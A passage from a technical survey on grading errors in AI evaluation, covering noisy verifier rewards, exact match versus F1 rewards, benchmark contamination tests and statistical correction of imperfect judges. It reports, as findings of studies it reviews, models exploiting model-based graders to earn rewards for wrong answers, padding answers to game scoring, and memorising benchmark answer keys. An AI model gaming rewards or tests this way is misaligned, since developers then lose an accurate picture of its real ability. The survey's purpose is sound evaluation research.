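In practice, models often tolerate a lot of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes the factor only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, which the formula doesn't predict. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found similar tolerance in programming. With false acceptances at 5%, raising false rejections from 5% to 50%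 left the best score almost unchanged (0.892 and 0.896), though with only one run per setting.

### Errors that a model can learn

The formula assumes that errors are random, but most errors in this field depend on the form of the answer. For example, EM rejects "It was known as Peking" every time, so a model can learn to stop writing it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors systematic and tested them on arithmetic problems, where they could build a perfect checker and then add faults to it. In one test, the checker rejected correct answers that used a common notation for formulas. The models first learned to avoid that notation, which delayed their progress somewhat, and then improved normally, reaching about the same level as with the perfect checker.

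False acceptances did more damage. When the checker accepted any number close to the right one, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50, so the reward then did little to make the models more exact. In other tests the checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% with one word and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. Rewarding the second word had led the model to use a method that gave wrong answers. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

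A wrong reference causes both kinds of error. If the key gives "K'iche'" as Mexico's largest ethnic group, a model that answers "Mestizos" is rejected however it words the answer, and it can earn the reward only by giving the wrong one. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced references with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

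### Search agents that learn the annotators' style

Search agents are language models that can query a search engine several times before they answer. Many developers train them on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA with EM as the main reward, a method associated with the 2025 system Search-R1. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained agents this way to study their faults. In late 2026, *CO-GRAFT* still used EM rewards on the same two training sets. *CAS* (2026) and *SOAR* (2026) combine EM with rewards for a correct format, while *GRASP* (2026) uses token F1 on HotpotQA.

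The false rejections found in NQ-Open should be at least as common here, because most training questions had only one annotator and their reference lists are probably less complete.

Kamalloo and colleagues' results suggest how much reward a model could gain from style alone. EM rejected 82% of the correct answers from zero-shot InstructGPT, which wrote sentences, but only 27% of those from EMDR², which had trained on the benchmark's short references. A model that moved from the first style to the second would earn about four times as much reward for the same correct answers.

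Developers remove part of this problem with the prompt. Wang, Wei and colleagues' prompt tells the agent to put a bare answer between two tags, and the checker ignores everything outside them. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, changed a small model's prompt and raised its average EM score about elevenfold, to 9.2%, before any training. Training then raised it to 35.2% in the best run. Better searching may explain some of both gains, but neither people nor a judge model re-scored the answers, so the share due to answer style is unknown.

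A short format doesn't help with "Jicheng", which receives no reward however the agent writes it. When a question has many correct answers, the agent receives a reward only if it picks one that the annotator happened to mark.

EM also gives the same reward whether an agent finds the correct answer or guesses it. In Wang, Wei and colleagues' tests, 23.4% of the smaller agent's attempts involved a repeated query, an invalid query or no search at all. That share fell to 7.0% when the researchers added an earlier training stage that rewarded the agent when its search results contained a reference answer.

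### Exact match or F1 as the reward

Token F1 gives partial credit, so it can separate answers that EM scores equally. Jayadas and colleagues trained the same 0.8-billion-parameter model with three rewards, three times each. After up to 180 steps, average EM scores on seven benchmarks were 27.1% with the EM reward, 30.5% with F1, and 30.7% with F1 plus a small reward for correct format. The EM reward produced the lowest score in all three sets of runs, even though EM was also the test measure.

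They suspect that EM gave too little feedback. Early in training, fewer than 5% of the model's answers matched a reference exactly. With five answers per question, at least 77% of the groups would contain no match, and under EM the model learns nothing from such a group. The EM-trained model also failed to finish on 22.8% of multi-hop questions (those that need several linked facts), compared with 12.7% for the F1-trained model. When it did finish after two searches, it was slightly more accurate than the others.

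There were only three runs, and they stopped early. By the end of the longest run, the EM-trained model had caught up with one of the other two models. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also found that F1 worked better than EM, using a 7-billion-parameter model. But Jayadas and colleagues cite another study in which plain F1 did worse than EM because the agent stopped giving final answers.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) switched its reward from EM to F1 because, under EM, its model wrote very long answers to improve the chance of including the right one. This is puzzling, since EM as usually defined would give such answers no reward. Containment scoring would reward them, and the program may have used a looser rule of that kind.

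F1 can also reward wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) gives an exact match a reward of 1 and any other answer its F1 score, if that score is at least 0.3. On the Beijing question, this reward would be 0.33 for "It was known as Peking", 0.50 for the wrong answer "Canton, not Peking" and 0 for "Jicheng".

### Better rules, a second check or a model as grader

The easiest repair is to improve the matching rules. In Xin's audit, changes to whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of one standard configuration's failures. That share is inflated because these changes made up half of the test cases, but the configuration also rejected them far more often than other rewrites (37% against about 3%). A few lines of code could fix most of these failures.

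However, ordinary language in the answer or the reference is much harder to cover with rules, and it was the main cause of false rejections in the real model outputs that Xu and colleagues studied. Looser rules can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers allowed a relative difference of 0.01%, so it accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

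Xu and colleagues instead trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to re-check only the answers that the rules reject. It adds about 6% to the cost of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without it:

| Benchmark | Rules only (%) | Rules and TinyV (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.65 | 32.40 |
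| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 |

Almost all of the 2.6-point gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard to check. The average on the other three benchmarks rises by only 0.2 points. The researchers also chose training questions on which the rules were known to reject correct answers, so training on an ordinary set of questions would probably produce a smaller gain. However, they scored the other three benchmarks with the rule-based checker, which may have hidden some of the improvement by rejecting correct answers there too.

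Huang and colleagues got a similar gain, from 55.0% to 57.3%, by having a small general-purpose model recheck answers that the rules had rejected. This took 25.7% more training time. On the training problems, the model accepted half of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, but 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong. On general science, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

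A more accurate second checker doesn't necessarily lead to a better model. When Huang and colleagues trained their small model specifically to grade, it made fewer mistakes on a fixed set of answers, but the best average score of the model trained with it fell to 55.6%. Models can learn to exploit a model-based grader's weaknesses and earn rewards for wrong answers.

Replacing the rules with a prompted judge like those used to score benchmarks can also weaken the signal from the start. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on mathematics in which a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a factor of 0.90. A language model wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a factor of 0.50. Rules with a second check on rejections are therefore the better choice for short mathematical answers. There is a stronger case for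 a model where rules miss most of the correct answers, as in general science, but developers need to audit what it accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the rewards and answers seen during training are generally not enough to reveal false acceptances, so someone has to check correctness separately.

None of these repairs corrects a wrong reference. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate a checker's error rates and adjust the rewards. Their method gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics, but it assumes that errors are random. The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found that worked for wrong references was checking them again.

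## Testing whether a system generalises or remembers

Even when answers are graded correctly, the score can mislead, since a system may answer a question only because the question and its answer were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Early question-answering systems had a simpler version of this problem because developers trained them on a benchmark's official training questions, and many of the test questions asked the same things.

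### Repeated questions in three benchmarks

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) measured this overlap in NQ-Open, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The benchmarks' creators had split the questions randomly into training and test sets, and no question appeared word for word in both.

A program cleaned up the references in the same way EM does, then checked whether each test reference also appeared among the training references. To find repeated questions, annotators read up to 50 training questions with a similar reference for each of 1,000 test questions per benchmark, and marked any that asked the same thing and had the same answer.

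| Benchmark | Test answers also in the training set | Test questions also in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% |

One NQ-Open test question is "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and a training question is "who played pink in the movie the wall". In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words.

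Lewis and colleagues then split the EM scores by type of question. These are the results for NQ-Open:

| System | All | Repeated question | New question, old answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (searches Wikipedia) | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR (searches Wikipedia) | 41.3% | 69.4% | 34.6% | 19.3% |
| T5-11B (answers from memory) | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
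| BART (answers from memory) | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Copying the most similar training question's answer | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0% |

The program in the last row can only produce answers it has already seen, and it did as well as BART. T5-11B beat FiD on repeated questions but fell far behind it on new ones.

The drops probably overstate how much the systems relied on memory, because EM probably makes fewer mistakes on repeated questions than on the rest. A question counted as repeated only if its training and test references agreed, which favours questions with one settled answer. Suppose the training set also had the question about Beijing's former name, with "Jicheng" as the reference instead of "Peking". The annotators would not have counted the pair as a repeat, and a system that had memorised "Jicheng" would have lost a point on the test. The new answers include strings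 like "1,020 – 1,080 kg", which a correct system could easily write differently. Still, EM rejected only about a quarter of the correct answers from EMDR², another system trained on NQ-Open, so false rejections can't explain most of a fall from 67.6% to 0.8%.

### New combinations and new names

A test question can be new in different ways. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) broke each question into its question word, verb, named entities and other details. They called a test question a new combination if all its parts occurred in the training questions but never together in one of them, and a new-entity question if it named a person, place or thing absent from the training questions. Four annotators checked the sorting.

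On NQ-Open, FiD scored 78.9% on repeated questions, 47.7% on new entities and 40.0% on new combinations. The other search-based systems also scored lowest on new combinations. T5-11B, which can't look anything up, scored lowest on new entities, with 12.6% compared with 17.5% on new combinations. More than half of its answers to both kinds of question also occurred in the training data, often as the answer to a similar question.

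Unfamiliar names therefore seem to cause little difficulty for a system that can search. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the new names, in both the questions and the supporting passages, with names from the training set, and accuracy hardly changed.

The low score on new combinations is harder to interpret. One of the paper's examples is "when is the next scandal episode coming out", paired with a training question about the next episode of *Fairy Tail*. The answer depends on the date. If questions like this are more common among the new combinations, part of the gap comes from the reference answers.

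### Removing repeated questions leaves the learned style

Training on a benchmark also teaches a system the annotators' answer style, as InstructGPT's few-shot scores suggested. Testing only on new questions removes the advantage of memorised answers but not that of style, so the trained system can still get a higher exact match (EM) score than one that has the same knowledge but was not trained on the benchmark.

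A fairer comparison needs new questions and a grader that accepts different wordings. The re-test on TREC questions from 2002 came closer because the search-based systems had not been trained on those questions.

### Repeating a wrong reference

Errors in an answer key can help to detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised the key should repeat the wrong answers instead of giving different ones, as a model that has learned the subject should.

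Even a model that has never seen the answer key can match some wrong references, because it can make the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose a benchmark has 40 known wrong references, and models that can't have seen the key repeat 4 of them on average. If each is repeated independently with a probability of 10%, the standard deviation is √(40 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 1.9. A model that repeats 15 is almost six standard deviations above the average. Even then, it may have learned the errors from the sources that misled the annotators, such as the pharmacy slides behind one of HLE's wrong answers.

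*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, used a rough form of this test. It compared models' scores on faulty and sound questions in the seven subjects with the most errors. Scores were generally lower on the faulty questions, but in professional law and formal logic they were similar or higher, which the paper treats as possible evidence of memorisation. The evidence is weak because the faulty questions include more than those with wrong reference answers. In virology, for example, 33% of the questions had a wrong reference answer and another 14% were unclear, and a model can match the reference answer to an unclear question without having memorised it.

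*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 had memorised the labels in a public benchmark. The task is to choose which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as the sense of "field" in "oil field". Professional lexicographers changed 211 of the labels. If GPT-5.5 had memorised the old ones, the corrections should have lowered its score. Instead it gained 190 points and lost 5.

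This result is weaker than it looks because GPT-5.5 helped to choose the labels for review, and the selection favoured labels that models disputed. The lexicographers would therefore seldom have seen a wrong label that GPT-5.5 had memorised. The published scores reflect this selection, as they imply that GPT-5.5 matched only about 13 of the 96 reviewed labels that the lexicographers left unchanged. Claude Fable 5 gives better evidence because it took no part in the selection. It was right on about 209 of the 307 reviewed items that remained in the benchmark. Even if it matched all 96 unchanged labels, it must have given the corrected label on at least 113 of the other 211 items, so it can't have been repeating the old answer key throughout. A cleaner test would use errors that people had found without any model's help.

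The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark in which a model repairs a reported bug in public software and hidden tests decide whether the repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks, all ones that an older model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, much as EM requires an annotator's wording.

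GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one task, the model mentioned an unstated parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. This might be ordinary knowledge of the software, since the release notes describe the change. But models from three companies also reproduced parts of the benchmark. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task and the reference repair word for word. On such a benchmark, a model that remembers the reference repair may avoid false rejections that lower the scores of models that haven't seen it.

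### Questions written after training ended

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. But a new question needs a new reference answer, and nobody has had time to find any mistakes in it. Several of the specialists' original solutions in TheoPhysEval contained mistakes.

Questions about recent events also need an answer key with dates. A database that records when each fact was true can be used to generate the key automatically and update it later, although any errors in the database will carry over into the key. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) used such databases to test eight language models on current facts. When models had to give the right date as well as the right answer, scores on the Wikipedia questions fell by 21.7% on average. A benchmark that checks only the name of a president,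 for instance, doesn't show whether the model knows when the term began.

Comparing models trained before and after a benchmark's release can't provide the same evidence for old benchmarks. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, but for 9 of the benchmarks, none of the models had been trained before the release. When they used 69 models, the few trained before release were also much weaker than the others. The estimated effect of contamination on GSM8K scores was positive under one way of averaging and negative under another.

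### Invented people and invented rules

Another way to rule out memory is to ask about things that don't exist. In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called FictionalHot to test search agents. They sampled 10% of the questions from seven existing benchmarks and had GPT-5 replace the real names, so that Taylor Swift became "Lila Starling". GPT-5 also wrote encyclopedia-style articles about the invented people and things, which supply the reference answers. The researchers added these articles to a copy of Wikipedia for the agents to search.

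Without searching, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.8% on TriviaQA and 0.1% on FictionalHot. The contrast shows that the model was using stored knowledge, but not where that knowledge came from. Li and colleagues take it as a sign that TriviaQA's questions were in the training data, but a model trained on Wikipedia and not on TriviaQA would also fail questions about Lila Starling.

A more serious problem is that FictionalHot doesn't seem to measure how well search agents find and use its articles. Li and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter agent scored 6.1% when it searched the prepared collection and 5.9% when it searched Google, which has no articles about the invented people. The researchers say they expected this, but an agent that needs the articles should fall to almost zero without them.

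Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain the low scores, because Li and colleagues describe no human check of GPT-5's questions, articles or answers. Giving a model the right article directly would help test this. If it still failed often, either the questions or the reference answers would be at fault.

Testing models on invented rules avoids part of this difficulty because a program can calculate the correct answers. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and gives models examples of the new rules. Models still gave the ordinary arithmetic answer more often than chance would explain. This is the wrong-reference test with a known baseline, but it detects a general habit and can't show that a model has seen a particular benchmark.

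### Private keys and random keys

Keeping the test questions private prevents accidental contamination, and OpenAI now recommends privately written tasks graded by trained reviewers, despite the expense. In the meantime, it suggested moving to SWE-Bench Pro, which has public and private parts. OpenAI later reported that the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That rise could come from better models, exposure to the tasks, or both.

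Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2025), in *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark*, list the drawbacks of private tests. Everyone has to trust one organisation, which must maintain the test for years, and developers can still tune their models to it by submitting repeatedly to see the score. Secrecy also makes errors in the answer key harder to find. Outsiders found HLE's wrong answers because they could read them, whereas the physicists who audited CritPt had to solve its problems themselves.

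One way to detect memorisation is to publish answers that are correct but partly random. For example, a model might be asked to multiply 3 by 6 and add a number chosen at random from 1, 5, 10 and 15. The answers 19, 23, 28 and 33 are all correct, but the key contains only one. A model that hasn't seen the key can match it about 25% of the time at most, so a score clearly above 25% suggests that the model has seen it. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so a score of 30% would be very unlikely without access to the key.

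*CapBencher*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, develops this method and reports that the altered benchmarks still rank models in the same order. The random key deliberately omits some correct answers, so it rejects correct answers at a known rate. Ordinary errors in the key do more harm than usual because they affect the scores of memorising and honest models differently. If the organisers had miscalculated on a tenth of the questions, an honest model's ceiling would be about 22.5%, while a model that had memorised the key could still reach 100%. The benchmark would still detect memorisation, but it would underrate honest models. An auditor could catch only some of these mistakes, because a wrong sum plus a random number can equal a permitted answer by chance.

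### Reworded questions

A model that has memorised a question's exact wording should do worse when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. Testers can reuse the original reference answer, which saves work but keeps any errors in it. If the reference is wrong, a model that hasn't memorised it will usually be marked wrong on both versions, so the error has little effect on the difference between the two scores.

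Xiao and Cheng compared original and reworded questions from four benchmarks, using existing results for 47 public models. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models scored an average of 18.7 points higher on the original questions than on the reworded ones, after correction for a clean model's result. Models trained only on the official training questions showed no advantage on the original wording.

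The correction is needed because rewording lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best ending for a short text. Xiao and Cheng attribute this drop to harder questions. Some rewritten endings may also no longer fit the reference, and the two causes could not be told apart from the scores alone.

Among the 47 public models, the rankings on original and reworded questions were almost identical (a correlation of 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. Newly written questions confirmed an unusual advantage in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. These results support trusting the order of these models, which predate today's reasoning models. But the method can't detect contamination that all the models share, so their scores could all be too high. The inflation could be large. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*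 (2025), intensive training on the test questions raised one model's score by 6.5 points on MMLU and 32.6 on TruthfulQA.

Rewording a test also fails to detect a model that has learned the test's content in several wordings. Xiao and Cheng's first comparison missed models trained on the reworded questions themselves, and only the newly written questions detected them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that five of six models were sensitive to changes in MMLU's wording, and concluded that the more diffuse kind of memory can be detected only with new material.

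A benchmark's makers can instead reword the questions before publication so that the choice of words contains a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark. A model trained on the questions picks up traces of this pattern. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) trained small models on a watermarked test and detected these traces when the training had raised scores by only 5%, with less than a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm. The makers still have to check that each reworded question has the same answer as before.

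## Estimating true accuracy with an imperfect grader

Most benchmarks have too many questions for people to check every answer. Researchers can instead grade all the answers automatically, have people label a sample, and use those labels to correct the automatic score. The arithmetic is simple, but the corrected scores can be badly wrong when researchers use one set of labels for several systems.

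### The correction formula

Let θ be the system's true accuracy, p the share of its answers that the grader accepts, s the grader's sensitivity and t its specificity. The grader accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share 1 − t of the wrong ones, so

p = s × θ + (1 − t) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

A system that is always wrong would score 1 − t, and one that is always right would score s. The formula's numerator is the distance from 1 − t to p, and its denominator is the distance from 1 − t to s. In the invented example of 100 candidates, 70 of them correct, the grader had a sensitivity (s) of 0.714 and a specificity (t) of 0.90, and it accepted 53 candidates, so p was 0.53. The formula gives (0.53 − 0.10)/(0.714 − 0.10) = 0.43/0.614 = 0.70, which is the true accuracy.

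Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that the raw score equals the true accuracy at only one level, where false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, that level is 75%. The judge overrates systems below it and underrates systems above it, so a real difference of 10 points between two systems appears as 6 points.

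### The interval widens as s + t approaches 1

If s + t = 1, the grader accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so its score doesn't depend on the system's accuracy and the formula divides by zero. When s + t is just above 1, small errors in p cause large errors in the estimate. For example, when s + t is 1.1, an error of one point in p moves the estimate by ten points.

The approximate standard error is

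SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × t(1 − t)/m₀ ) / (s + t − 1)

Here n is the number of answers that only the grader has judged, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of answers that people labelled correct and wrong. Using the grader on more answers shrinks only the first term. The other two come from estimating s and t, and only more human labels reduce them. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, after small adjustments that make the interval more reliable when there are few labels.

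In simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels, ordinary 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The correction can still make results worse if there are too few labels. Lee and colleagues tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used each model's own labels to correct its win rate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a tenth of the votes as labels, the raw scores put six models in the right order in 86% of trials, while the corrected scores did so in 46%. With 40% of the votes as labels, the correction raised the share of trials with the right order from 61% to 75%.

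### Choosing which answers people label

Lee and colleagues advise starting with a pilot of about ten correct and ten wrong answers to get rough values of s and t. The remaining labels should then bring the sample close to the ratio

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − t)/(1 − s))

With p = 0.7, s = 0.9 and t = 0.7, the ratio is 0.74, so 200 labels should cover about 85 wrong answers and 115 correct ones. Researchers don't know which answers are wrong before labelling them, so reaching this ratio can mean labelling extra answers and discarding some. A random sample would contain about 67 wrong and 133 correct answers here, and its interval would be at most 2% wider. Random sampling is therefore usually good enough. If researchers instead choose answers by the judge's verdict and include too many rejected ones, they will underestimate the judge's sensitivity unless they weight the results.

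Labelling a random sample also gives a direct estimate of accuracy without any judge, and this is often the better use of the labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than 85% on both before the correction can beat direct labelling. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on multiple-choice exams, with eight models judging one another. Using a judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text exam and in none on an exam with images, even assuming that judging was free.

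High agreement with the answer key did not make a judge useful. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as scoring GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

These judges had no reference answers, so the results are too pessimistic for ordinary benchmark grading. The correct-or-wrong judge in Feng and colleagues' test of FactForm did have references, and it had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. By Lee and colleagues' condition, unlimited automatic grading with this judge would reduce the number of labels needed by 38% for a system that is right half the time, but by only 6% for one that is right 70% of the time.

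When labels are scarce, researchers can also limit s and t to plausible ranges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives these ranges from the labels themselves and estimates accuracy, sensitivity and specificity together. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. A 30% cut makes the typical error about 16% smaller.

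### One set of labels for several systems

Reusing one system's s and t for another saves labelling but can give very inaccurate estimates. If exact match (EM) accepts no wrong answers, then t = 1 and the formula becomes p/s. Under that assumption, EM accepted about 78% of DPR's correct answers (45.9/58.8) in the 2023 re-scoring of NQ-Open, but only 18% of zero-shot InstructGPT's (12.6/71.4). Dividing InstructGPT's EM score by DPR's rate gives an accuracy of 16% (12.6/0.78), whereas human graders put it at 71%. Dividing DPR's EM score by InstructGPT's rate gives an impossible 260%.

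These figures rely on the assumption about t, because Kamalloo and colleagues added answers to the key and don't report removing any. The assumption doesn't cause the failure, though, because if 7 of DPR's 138 matches had repeated wrong references, InstructGPT's corrected score would be even lower, about 10%.

A correction that uses the same s and t for every system widens the gaps between systems but can't change their ranking, because a higher p always gives a higher estimate. Here it would increase DPR's apparent lead over InstructGPT from 33 points to 43, although InstructGPT was actually 13 points ahead. Even a new prompt can require new labels, since EM accepted 45% of InstructGPT's correct answers when the prompt contained examples.

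A language-model judge that is given the references can have the same problem. In Valjakka and colleagues' data, GPT-5-mini, prompted to judge factual correctness, accepted 94% of Gemma-2-9B's correct answers but only 78% of Mistral-7B's. It accepted 46% of Mistral's answers overall, close to the 49% that the human annotator accepted. Correcting that score with the error rates measured on Gemma's answers lowers it to 37%, much further from the human annotator's figure.

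Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this risk using questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The judges read two models' reasoning without seeing their final answers or the answer key. In biology, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8%. One judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the rates measured on Qwen, Gemma's fell from 69.9% to 24.4%. Gemma then appeared to be 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, when it was actually 5 points ahead. With Gemma's own rates, s + t was only 1.09, so the interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%.

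Fiedler recommends measuring s + t − 1 separately for each system and not sharing labels if the values clearly differ. But sharing can be unsafe even when the values are similar. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on system A, and 80% for both on system B. The sums are equal, yet correcting A with B's rates turns a true accuracy of 70% into 87%. Something similar happened when Mistral Large judged answers to the engineering questions. The difference between the sums for Gemma and Qwen could have been due to chance, but the judge's specificity was 64% on Gemma's answers and 80% on Qwen's. Correcting both systems with shared rates turned Gemma's true lead of 1 point into 21 points. Researchers should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity individually.

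PPI++ did best in Fiedler's tests. It starts from the share of labelled answers that people accepted, then adjusts it if the judge accepts a larger or smaller share of the unlabelled answers than of the labelled ones. If the judge is poor, PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels. It needs human labels for every system, and its estimates can still be inaccurate. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points.

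### Labels of agreement and labels of fact

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's references are wrong, and a system answers 80% of the questions correctly, including 80% of those with wrong references. If the labellers only compare answers with the key, and the system never gives the same wrong answer as the key, they will accept 76% of its answers. A judge that compares answers perfectly will appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, so the correction will leave the system's score at 76%. Adding more labels will narrow the interval around 76% without correcting the error.

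The kind of label also affects a grader's measured accuracy. If a grader accepts "Jicheng" when the key lists only "Peking", the verdict is correct under labels of fact but a false acceptance under labels of agreement. Kamalloo and colleagues used labels of fact, as did Feng and colleagues in their test of FactForm, whereas EVOUNA's own labels are labels of agreement.

Labels described as factual can still depend on the reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues' definition of factual correctness allows true additions but counts an answer as wrong if it contradicts the reference. Under that rule, "Mestizos" would be wrong if the reference were "K'iche'". Their annotators also compared each answer with the reference first. To detect errors in the references, labellers need to decide whether an answer is true before they see the reference.

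That takes longer and leads to more disagreement. Labellers also make mistakes, and Choi and colleagues show that these bias the estimate no matter how many answers people label. Researchers can correct for this bias with the same formula if experts determine the correct labels for a smaller sample, though the extra step adds uncertainty.

### What to report with a score

Consistent practices for evaluating AI systems "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A hypothetical example shows what evaluators should report alongside a score on a benchmark like NQ-Open.

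A system answers 3,610 questions, and people label a random 400 of its answers for factual correctness, finding 280 correct and 120 wrong. The judge accepts 258 of the 280 correct answers and rejects 111 of the 120 wrong ones, so s = 92.1% and t = 92.5%. It accepts 2,140 of the 3,210 unlabeled answers, so p = 66.7%.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 66.7% | 65.0% to 68.3% |
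| Human labels alone | 70.0% | 65.5% to 74.5% |
| Correction formula | 69.9% | 66.1% to 73.6% |
| PPI++ | 69.9% | 67.1% to 72.8% |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but that interval does not account for the judge's mistakes and does not contain the other three estimates. PPI++ is the best choice here because the labels are a random sample of this system's answers. If the labelled answers come from an easier or harder set than the one being scored, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets, the correction formula is safer because Lee and colleagues show that PPI++ becomes biased in that case.

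The published result could then state:

| Item | What the report says |
|---|---|
| Score | 70% factually correct (95% interval 67% to 73%), estimated with PPI++; the judge's raw score was 66.7% |
| Grader | Exact model version, full prompt and temperature; the judge saw the references; sensitivity 92.1%, specificity 92.5% |
| Sample | 400 of this system's answers, chosen at random; two people judged each one without seeing the reference, and a third settled disagreements; their kappa |
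| Interval | Covers the choice of questions and of labelled answers, but not mistakes by the labellers |
| Key | Version and date; the labellers found wrong references for 24 of the 400 questions (6%, interval 4% to 8%) |

Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a different prompt, judge or temperature can change results enough to reverse a ranking, and that standard intervals don't include this variation. Researchers can check for this effect by grading the answers again with a second prompt and remeasuring s and t on the same 400 labels. The raw score may change, but the corrected score should stay about the same.

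To compare this system with another, the researchers should label the second system's answers to the same 400 questions. They can then report an interval for the difference in accuracy, along with the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each system's answers.
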